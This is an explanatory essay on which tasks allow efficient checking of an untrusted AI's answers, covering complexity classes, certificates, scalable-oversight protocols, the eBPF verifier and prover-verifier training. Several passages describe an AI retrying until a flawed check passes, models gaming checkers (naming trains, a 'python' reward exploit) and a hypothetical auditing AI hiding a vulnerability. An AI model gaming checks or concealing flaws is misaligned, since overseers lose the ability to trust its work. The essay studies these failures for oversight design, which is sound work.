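# Which Tasks Allow Efficient Verification of an Untrusted AI's Answers

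## What it means to verify an untrusted answer

Verifying an answer means establishing whether it is correct without relying on the party that produced it. People who use AI systems have to do this more and more often, because the systems give them proofs, programs, forecasts and advice that they could not have produced themselves. Some of these answers take far less work to check than to find. For others, nobody knows an easy way to check, and for some it is unclear what a check would consist of.

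Suppose someone multiplies two 1000-digit prime numbers and asks an AI to recover them from the product. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* calls finding the primes "practically impossible", but anyone can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying the two numbers and comparing the result with the original product. The result does not depend on how the AI found the numbers or what its developers trained it to do.

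A city council then asks the same AI whether to charge drivers for entering the centre, and the AI recommends the charge, with twenty pages of reasons. The council has no check like multiplication for this answer. The effects will take years to appear, the city will never see what would have happened without the charge, and the councillors disagree about what would count as success. They can read the AI's reasons, but a capable system could probably have written twenty good pages against the charge.

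Computer scientists call the party that supplies an answer and evidence for it the prover, here the untrusted AI. The verifier is the weaker but trusted party that accepts or rejects the answer, and it can be a person, a program or a trusted model. The specification is the exact statement of what counts as a correct answer. Even a simple specification can be wrong. If the one for the factorisation requires only two whole numbers whose product is N, then 1 and N satisfy it, so it must also require both numbers to be greater than 1. The council has asked a question without specifying what counts as a correct answer.

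*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the outputs of powerful AI models, defines two properties of a check. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a correct answer, and soundness means that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect one, except with small probability. A check needs both, since a verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting every answer, or soundness alone by rejecting every answer. The paper's main theorem only guarantees that the small probability is at most 1/3, but the verifier can bring it below one in three billion by repeating such a check twenty times with fresh random choices and rejecting if any run fails.

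A result from July 2026 shows how little a verifier may need to know about the prover. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false, and credited Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. If the Jacobian determinant of such a map, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the map should have an inverse that is also built from polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints the counterexample, which sends a point (x, y, z) to three new coordinates. With u = 1 + xy, they are:

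$$u^3z + y^2u(1+3u), \qquad y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(1+3u), \qquad 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to the same point, (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Several mathematicians independently confirmed this counterexample to the conjecture, which had stood for decades. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* attributes the ease of checking to the formula's brevity.

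### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by how much computation they require. It usually counts a computation as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth, such as $2^n$ for an input of length $n$, eventually exceeds any fixed power.

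P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as checking whether two given numbers multiply to a third. A verifier can in principle ignore the prover and solve a problem in P itself, although even polynomial time may be too long for a large input.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence, called a certificate, that a verifier can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The general problem, in which the size of the group is part of the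 input, is called Clique.

For problems in coNP, the "no" answers have short evidence. A list of names would refute the claim that Facebook contains no such group of 300 if the claim were false, but if it is true, nobody knows what short evidence would show this for networks in general. Cook asks how you know whether you've looked hard enough, and adds that some problems do have certificates showing that no solution exists. The difference matters for AI systems because checking a reported bug in a program is very different from checking a claim that the program has no bugs.

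PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A single winning line of play proves little, since the opponent might have replied differently, and a full strategy must cover a number of replies that grows exponentially with the size of the board. A verifier can still check such claims efficiently through an interactive proof, in which it questions the prover instead of only reading what the prover submits.

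Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP, and all three classes lie inside PSPACE.

### What P ≠ NP would establish

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that at least one problem in NP lies outside P. As Fortnow explains, a fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including Clique, would yield a fast method for all of them. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers every instance of Clique correctly, even though checking a proposed group is easy.

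P ≠ NP is a claim about solving every instance, and the hard instances might be ones that nobody meets. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true but the algorithm too slow to use. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for Clique, but not ones that run in far less than exponential time. It also wouldn't show that factoring is hard, because nobody has shown that a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring would give one for Clique.

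The restriction to NP matters more for someone deciding whether to trust an AI. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes P = NP as the idea that everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable. If that idea is false, some answers are easy to check but hard to find. This doesn't apply to answers that are hard to check, such as the answer to the council's question. Whether checking is easier than finding across the tasks people actually give to AI is a separate dispute that no theorem about NP can settle.

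As of early December 2026, P versus NP is open. Fortnow and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how soon it will be proved. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof "is not far". Eight days later, Fortnow restated his old position: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

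Aaronson was reacting to a run of AI results. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The statement concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the new proofs show that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. The next day OpenAI released a proof of a lower limit on the computation needed to multiply matrices. Aaronson had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

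In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow concluded more narrowly that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and that the proof supplies no technique for handling ordinary computation's full power. To prove P ≠ NP, one must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. A commenter named Patrick objected that the Kepler conjecture once looked hopeless for a similar reason, since a proof had to rule out every possible way of packing spheres, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

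Fortnow's technical point stands, but recent experience gives reason to doubt long forecasts. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, recalls that in January 2026 he expected another central problem of the field, the Unique Games Conjecture, to take ten to twenty more years. It took about seven months.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

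The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, another of the problems equivalent to Clique. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies all of them. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c > 0.

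In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The algorithm even counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI's algorithm, as described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), does the same for a formula with n variables and m conditions. The number of steps is $2^E$ multiplied by a polynomial in n + m, and the exponent E is of the order

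$$E = O\!\left(\frac{n\,\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained, 18-page refutation, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The exponent in OpenAI's bound grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant that the O-notation hides and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent equals n at about 65,000 variables and falls to half of n only when the number of variables has 78 digits. The algorithm is even further from practical use. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version achieving this bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, and no computer could store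 a larger input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method behind today's practical 3-SAT programs.

So the gap between finding and checking a 3-SAT solution is now provably smaller than exponential, but in practice it has not changed. The refutation also helps less with other NP problems than one might expect. For example, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly $2^n$ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow credits Bernardo Subercaseaux with one general consequence. If a standard theoretical machine can check a proposed solution in T steps, then a computer can decide whether any solution exists in time $2^{O(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T})}$. This is also less than exponential in T by a slowly growing margin. None of this is close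 to P = NP. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives his confidence in P ≠ NP as 97% before the refutation, 95% after it and 96% once VP ≠ VNP had been proved.

Faster search doesn't weaken checks such as multiplying two factors together or looking up pairs of friends, but it can weaken a check that is sound only as long as some problem stays hard. Guan and colleagues cite the refutations for this reason. The short proofs used on blockchains rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, and the authors doubt that scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, should rest on such assumptions while AI keeps challenging them.

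### What a check costs

Complexity classes measure computing time, but a check also uses other resources. Guan and colleagues describe an AI that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which of many laws the company broke. A legal expert could check the output by reading all the records, but this would be very expensive. Human judgment is the scarce resource here, so a good check would consult the expert on only a few points.

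In their experiment, the verifier checked a majority vote over the verdicts of a small image classifier, which stood in for the human judge. At the largest size, 67 million verdicts, the verifier consulted a median of 80 and used about an eighth of the computing time that taking the vote directly would have required. At the smallest size, 256 verdicts, it consulted 76 and took roughly 7,000 times as long as the direct vote. On the larger votes, the prover needed about 60 times as much computing to produce the evidence as the vote itself required. For more complicated computations, the verifier would also have to process a description of the computation once in advance, but it could reuse the result for many inputs. The authors concede that for a plain majority vote the verifier could have sampled some verdicts without using a prover, so the figures are better evidence about computing requirements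 than about usefulness.

Then somebody has to write the specification. For the factorisation this takes one line. For a theorem it means translating the statement into a formal language, and Gasarch warns that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended, even if Lean has no bugs. Szeider compared the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation of ETH with the intended result and found that it does express that result, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. That comparison took an expert, and no proof checker could have made it. For the council, writing the specification would be most of the work, because the councillors would have to decide what they want from the charge.

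### Random errors and selected errors

The protection an imperfect check gives depends on where the errors come from. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong for reasons unrelated to the check, and the check catches 99% of wrong answers. About one wrong answer gets through, alongside 900 right ones. In this case, it makes sense to measure the AI's error rate on a sample and ask whether it is acceptable, as Cook describes doing in some of his consulting work.

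Now suppose the AI can run the same check itself and submits only answers that pass. On a question it cannot answer correctly, it generates wrong candidates until one passes. If each wrong candidate has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one will pass 63% of the time in a hundred attempts and 99% of the time in five hundred. The check is as accurate as before on each candidate, but the only wrong answers the verifier receives are those the check fails to catch. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive. Training that rewards answers for passing a check has a similar effect, and so does a user who asks for many answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

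The definition of soundness covers this case, because it applies to every possible prover, including one that knows the check in full and searches for its weaknesses. Such a prover must not know the verifier's random choices in advance. Cryptographers also account for how many times a prover can try. In one of the proof systems that Guan and colleagues tested, a cheating prover can retry in private until it gets challenges it can answer, so the designers require that breaking the system take about $2^{128}$ steps. In Guan and colleagues' own protocol, the verifier sees every attempt, and they accept a chance of error of about $2^{-40}$ per attempt. Checking factors by multiplication needs no such allowance, because no wrong pair will pass, however many the AI tries.

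## How to tell whether a task can be verified

People who use an AI's answers can find out most of what matters about verifying a task by asking five questions about it before they look at any answer. They don't need to know the task's complexity class, which few of them could name. Many real tasks have some parts that can be checked efficiently and others that can't, so it helps to ask the questions about each part separately.

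### Five questions

If a task has a written specification that a program can apply, the verifier can leave the checking to software. Otherwise, somebody has to write one, or people have to judge the answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that the usual advantage of checking over generating depends on already having a standard, and that writing out the full set of acceptable answers is itself a hard generation task for language models. *LLM verification* (2025) recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, such as a checklist. For a tax return, the checklist would contain the tax authority's rules. This works well when the rules exist independently of the AI. If the AI chooses the items itself, it can omit the one its answer fails, so the verifier should approve the checklist before using it.

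If every right answer has short evidence, the verifier should ask for a certificate. A verifier that makes random choices can check a product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) much faster than it could compute one, although *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) describes matrix multiplication as having no shortcut for checking, unlike Sudoku, where anyone can quickly check a completed grid. So if a task seems to lack short evidence, it is worth looking for a program checker or an interactive proof before giving up. For small tasks, the verifier needs none of these methods because it can do the task itself. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it.

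One test is whether both "yes" and "no" answers have short evidence. Often only one does. If an AI is asked whether Facebook has a group of 300 mutual friends, it can prove a "yes" by listing them, but its "no" proves nothing by itself. An interactive proof can sometimes supply the missing evidence, if the question is precise and the prover is powerful enough. Otherwise the verifier may have to rely on spot checks, which can limit how common errors are but can easily miss a single one.

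If the answer rests on human judgment, the verifier can at best reduce how much of that judgment is needed. Debate between two AIs is meant to narrow a disagreement to a point that a person can decide, spot checks consult the person on a random sample of points, and a model judge imitates the person's verdicts. If competent people would disagree about the answer, even a perfect check of this kind shows only that one of them would approve.

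A task is easier to verify if its outcome soon shows whether the answer was right. When outcomes arrive quickly and often, the verifier can run tests or keep score. Wei's counterexample is a diet of bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in a moment but which takes years to evaluate. Outcomes can also be hard to interpret. In a comment on his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), imagines 100 workers who each build one part of a product. If the product fails, the worker who made the backup connector may never learn whether it was at fault.

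### A timetable, a security audit and a tax reform

Suppose a school asks an AI for next year's timetable. The rules are easy to specify: no teacher, class or room may be double-booked, every class must get its hours, and part-time staff must have their days off. A proposed timetable is its own certificate, because a program can check it against every rule in well under a second. If the school forgot a rule, it will probably find out in the first week of term. A claim that no timetable satisfies the rules is harder to verify. Sometimes there is a short proof, for instance that the science classes need 130 laboratory hours a week and the laboratories offer only 120, but nobody knows how to give one in general. The same problem arises if the AI claims that its timetable is the best possible, since that means no better one exists.

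When an AI audits software for security, it can support each vulnerability it reports with an attack that the verifier runs on an isolated copy. These attacks don't show that the list is complete. An AI that wanted to leave a way in could report ten real vulnerabilities and omit an eleventh. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that showing code is free of vulnerabilities may require exhaustive formal verification or a full audit. Formal verification can certify that vulnerabilities are absent, but only for the properties that somebody has specified, and under assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. Later events also provide less evidence than they do for the timetable. A break-in proves that the audit missed something, but a year without a known break-in proves little, and the owner may never notice a successful attack.

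A finance ministry might ask an AI whether to replace the tax on house sales with an annual tax on land. The ministry can't check the whole answer against existing rules, as it could a tax return, because the question is what the rules should be. It can easily check some parts by rerunning the revenue calculation under the stated assumptions and looking up every statute the AI cites. The forecast of how landowners will respond can be tested only after several years, and only for the option the ministry chooses. Whether it is fair to tax a pensioner with a valuable garden is a matter of judgment, and voters disagree about it. The ministry should therefore ask for these parts separately, so that a correct calculation doesn't make the rest seem more credible.

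### Whether checking is easier than generating

People who hope to delegate work to AI often rely on the idea that checking an answer is generally easier than generating one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator that proposes candidates and tests each one, so the gap in difficulty is the amount of computation the search takes. Conversely, if a question has one right answer and you have a trusted method of finding it, you can check a proposed answer by finding the right one and comparing them, so checking is hardly harder than generating. But this doesn't help someone whose only method of finding the answer is the untrusted AI.

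Wentworth offered a counterexample to the general idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as one that prints a single word. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Wentworth concluded that the idea holds only for problems in NP, which makes it a much less impressive claim.

The example is correct, but it compares two different tasks, because the generator picks one convenient program while the verifier has to handle every program. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a verifier doesn't have to do this. Suppose Christiano asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. He can reject it and ask for another. A verifier that accepts only programs without loops or recursion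 will never accept one that runs forever, and an honest generator can easily comply. The verifier stays sound but becomes less complete, because it rejects many programs that contain loops but do halt.

The same reply works when the generator knows something that the verifier doesn't. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product cannot easily confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The generator knows the factors and can provide them.

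Wentworth argued that an adversary will search for whatever fools the verifier. Christiano agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender has to look everywhere an attacker could have hidden a flaw. But he argued that whoever finds the flaw can usually demonstrate it, so the verifier can delegate the search to other AIs. As evidence, he cited a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour. In the entries he had seen, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth comes out anyway, such as when someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can attack the system.

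I think Christiano has the stronger argument about reported flaws. But his argument doesn't help with the other half of the security audit, because fixing every reported flaw doesn't establish that none remain.

A more serious difficulty is that people can overlook defects without realizing it. In his post about Christiano, Wentworth writes that if he closely researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, he would usually find it bad in ways that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix defects that buyers overlook, and he expects delegated alignment research to have the same problem. Rejecting whatever you cannot confirm does not prevent this, because the buyer believes he has confirmed that the refrigerator is fine.

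Several commenters disagreed with Wentworth's post. One said it argues against the claim that checking is *easy*, when the claim at issue is that checking is *easier* than generating. On this view, a refrigerator's hidden defect counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the defect. Another wrote that the post misdescribes Christiano, who thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. A third had studied popular products closely and mostly discovered merits, not defects. Wentworth says the claim about household goods would be costly to test, so for now it is an impression.

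The distinction between "easier" and "easy" is fair, but it doesn't help the buyer. If generating an answer takes ten years and checking it takes one, checking is easier, but a verifier who must decide by Friday still can't do it. I think the most useful comment was that choosing the best refrigerator is not a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody has written down what makes one best. With a formula for that, the buyer could score every model in the shop. A verifier can rely on Christiano's rule when the specification includes everything that matters, but Wentworth's buyer has left something out and won't discover it by applying the specification more carefully.

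### What it costs to accept only checkable answers

Linux's eBPF system follows the rule of rejecting what it cannot confirm. It lets developers run their own programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but only after a built-in verifier proves that each program is safe, including that it halts. To get around the halting problem, the verifier rejects programs it cannot analyse. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), these include any with unbounded loops and any longer than a million instructions, or 4,096 for users without special privileges.

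The verifier rejects some good programs this way. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections that developers had reported or that came from the kernel's own tests. In 191 of them the program had a bug, but in the other 44 (19%) its source code was correct, and the fix was needed in the compiler, the environment or the verifier. The 19% is a share of rejections, so we can't infer from it what fraction of safe programs the verifier rejects. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 changes to popular projects in which developers had reworked safe code only to get it past the verifier. One design that needed two programs ended up with seven.

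Better analysis can let a verifier accept some of the safe programs it would otherwise reject. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes an improved verifier that accepts five safe programs the standard one rejects, while still rejecting all 1,514 of the kernel's tests that should fail. But even a strict verifier can be unsound. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical bug in the verifier can let unsafe programs through. Jia and colleagues add that eBPF's safety model is designed to prevent programming errors and does not cover malicious attacks, so its record is poor evidence of how it would perform against a prover that searches for such bugs.

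Training a language model to give checkable answers can reduce its accuracy. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. Models trained only for correct answers wrote solutions that people had trouble checking in limited time. When a model was also trained to convince a smaller verifier, its solutions were easier to check, but its accuracy was about 60% instead of 80%. This loss is known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger loss with a smaller model, whose accuracy was 22.3% instead of 57.0%. They then left the solver unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. This suggests that much of the tax is avoidable, although they did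 not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

If an AI can retry until an answer passes, a stricter verifier makes the accepted answer more reliable only if it reduces the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger proportion than that of right ones. Suppose half of the AI's attempts are right, the attempts are independent, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The accepted answer is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, and getting one takes about two attempts on average. If stricter format rules cut the acceptance rate of right answers to 10% but leave that of wrong answers at 1%, the accepted answer is wrong about 9% of the time, and getting one takes about 18 attempts.

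### Verifier's law, and why trainable does not mean sound

Wei's essay proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The essay gives five criteria for easy verification: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can bring a task closer to meeting these criteria.

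These criteria describe a good signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Such a signal only has to be right on average over the attempts the model makes, whereas soundness concerns the worst answer any prover could find.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies that show how far apart the two can be. Let $\rho^+$ be the false acceptance rate and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that the check rejects. If errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

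$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

and in theory the model learns in the right direction whenever J is positive. In one experiment the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with correct rewards. (Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.) Nobody would use that check to decide whether to accept a single answer, since it passes two wrong answers in five.

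Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports a less artificial case. Models had to find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule labelled the given trains correctly, and a model trained against it increasingly listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a general rule. An otherwise identical model did not learn to do this when its checker renamed the trains before testing the rule.

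A sound check can still be useless for training if the model never passes it. Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question gives the model nothing to learn from if they all fail. For example, multiplication is a perfect check on the factors of a 2000-digit number, but a model guessing at those factors would earn no reward in any practical amount of time.

### Three kinds of task in a 2026 taxonomy

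Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, classifies tasks by how far the input determines the output. Write X for the input and Y for the desired output, H(Y) for the uncertainty about the output, and I(X;Y) for the part of it that the input removes. No model can exceed the reliability ceiling

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u .$$

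The gap $\delta_r$ comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, and the gap $\delta_u$ comes from subjective factors that have no fixed value. A task is fully verifiable if both gaps are zero, as in arithmetic or code with a complete specification. It is ideally verifiable if only $\delta_r$ is positive, as in medical diagnosis, where more tests could determine the answer. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable because $\delta_u$ is positive. Majumdar proves that no fixed verifier can always be right on these tasks, because evaluators disagree about which outputs are acceptable.

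An appendix relates the three kinds to P, to NP (with the missing information as the certificate) and to problems without efficient verifiers. Majumdar cautions that this is "not a formal equivalence", and that a fully verifiable task may still be computationally intractable. For example, the halting problem counts as fully verifiable because a program's text determines whether it halts, although no algorithm solves the problem. The comparison with NP is also loose, because a certificate is equally convincing whoever supplies it, while a blood test result that an untrusted AI reports still needs checking.

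The taxonomy is a good guide to whether a task has a definite right answer, but it gives little indication of whether anyone can check that answer. It also has no obvious category for facts that don't exist yet, such as the revenue from a land tax three years from now. Majumdar advises leaving the subjective part of a task to a human evaluator and automating the rest. For the tax reform, ministers would decide how much weight to give fairness relative to revenue, and the AI would work out which option does best by that weighting.

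## Asking for a certificate

A verifier who wants a certificate should decide how to check it before asking for it. The check is a relation R(x, y) between a question x and a piece of evidence y. The verifier must be able to compute R in time polynomial in the length of x, and some y must satisfy R exactly when the answer to x is "yes". The verifier sends x to the AI, receives y and computes R(x, y). If the relation holds, the answer is "yes", whoever supplied the evidence. If it doesn't hold, the verifier still doesn't know the answer, because there may be a valid y that the AI failed to find or withheld.

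Consider whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². Can someone divide the numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither group contains a complete triple of this kind? To write this as a logical formula, let the variable $p_i$ be true if the number i goes into the first group. Each triple then adds two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

$$(p_3 \lor p_4 \lor p_5) \land (\lnot p_3 \lor \lnot p_4 \lor \lnot p_5)$$

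The first condition requires at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group, and the second requires at least one to be in the second group. For n = 7824, the formula has 18,930 conditions. It has only 6,492 variables because the other numbers belong to no triple. Here x is the formula, y is a list of true and false values, and R(x, y) holds if the list satisfies every condition. Heule, Kullmann and Marek found a list that works (*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, 2016), and a computer can check it in a second.

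Other certificates work the same way, including a formal proof of a theorem and a working attack on a program with a security flaw.

### Programs that supply evidence with every answer

Users of ordinary software also receive answers they can't judge. When asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica answered 2. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports this bug and argues that complex programs should supply evidence with every answer. A certifying algorithm supplies this evidence, and a much simpler program, the checker, verifies it.

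Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this principle after a mistake in their software library, LEDA, which included a program that decided whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing, and they needed some days to find the bug. The later version supports a "yes" with a layout. It supports a "no" by pointing out a part of the network that has one of two forbidden patterns, such as five points that are all connected to each other. To check a "no", a user has to understand why these patterns can't be drawn without a crossing, which takes a few lines to prove. The user doesn't need to know the harder theorem that every undrawable network contains one of these patterns, which guarantees that the program can always find evidence.

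The program has about 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that with a checker, an error goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong answer and the checker accepts the invalid evidence for it. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but an untrusted AI might search for invalid evidence that the checker accepts, so the checker must be correct.

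### Proving that a plan is the best

Linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, has short certificates even for the claim that no better solution exists. Suppose a workshop makes x tonnes of one product, earning 3 per tonne, and y tonnes of another, earning 2 per tonne. Labour limits it to x + y ≤ 4, materials limit it to x + 3y ≤ 6, and customers will buy at most 3 tonnes of the first product, so x ≤ 3. Neither amount can be negative. An AI recommends x = 3 and y = 1. The owner can confirm that this plan satisfies every limit and earns 3·3 + 2·1 = 11.

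To prove that no plan earns more, the AI supplies a multiplier for each limit: 2, 0 and 1. The owner multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

$$3x + 2y = 2(x+y) + 0(x+3y) + 1\cdot x \;\le\; 2\cdot 4 + 0\cdot 6 + 1\cdot 3 = 11$$

This covers every possible plan, although the owner has looked at only one. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

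The general version uses the same steps. Write the limits as Ax ≤ b with x ≥ 0, where x now stands for the whole list of amounts, and write the profit as $c^Tx$. If the multipliers u are not negative and $u^TA \ge c^T$, then

$$c^Tx \;\le\; u^TAx \;\le\; u^Tb.$$

The right-hand side is a ceiling on profit, and a plan that reaches it must be optimal. The strong duality theorem guarantees that whenever an optimal plan exists, some multipliers give a ceiling equal to its profit. Worse multipliers still give a valid ceiling. For example, the multipliers 3, 0 and 0 prove that the workshop can't earn more than 12, so a plan earning 11 is at most 1 short of the best.

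Multipliers can also prove that no plan exists. If the owner insists on a profit of at least 12, the multipliers 2, 0 and 1 show that this would require 12 ≤ 11, which is false. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a Farkas certificate, and *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) notes that a program that checks one is much simpler than a program that solves the problem. The argument that a school can't fit 130 hours of science into 120 laboratory hours is a Farkas certificate.

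Duality is less reliable when the answer must consist of whole units. McConnell and colleagues describe a small network in which the shortest round trip through every point has length 10. The usual linear version of the problem allows a trip to use half of a connection, and its optimum is 9. Multipliers for that version can therefore prove only that every trip has length at least 9, not that no trip is shorter than 10.

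### Where short certificates run out

Heule and colleagues also proved that any division of the numbers from 1 to 7825 into two groups leaves a complete triple in one of them. Their short explanation is that in every valid division of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in one group, and 625 and 7800 are in the other. The number 7825 then can't join either group, because 5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825². Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the claim about every valid division is as hard to verify as the theorem.

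The evidence is a proof of unsatisfiability, which derives new conditions from the formula until it reaches a contradiction. For example, "A or B" and "not A or B" together imply B, while "A or not B" and "not A or not B" together imply not B, so no assignment satisfies all four. Each step is easy to check, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

For 7825, the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. The researchers split the problem into a million parts and spent about 35,000 hours of processor time solving them. Even compressed, the proof took up 14 terabytes, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how to split the problem. With this file, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Together, these steps take more than four-fifths as much processor time as finding the proof did, while checking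 the division for 7824 takes a second. A much shorter proof may exist, and the researchers ask whether there is one that people could read.

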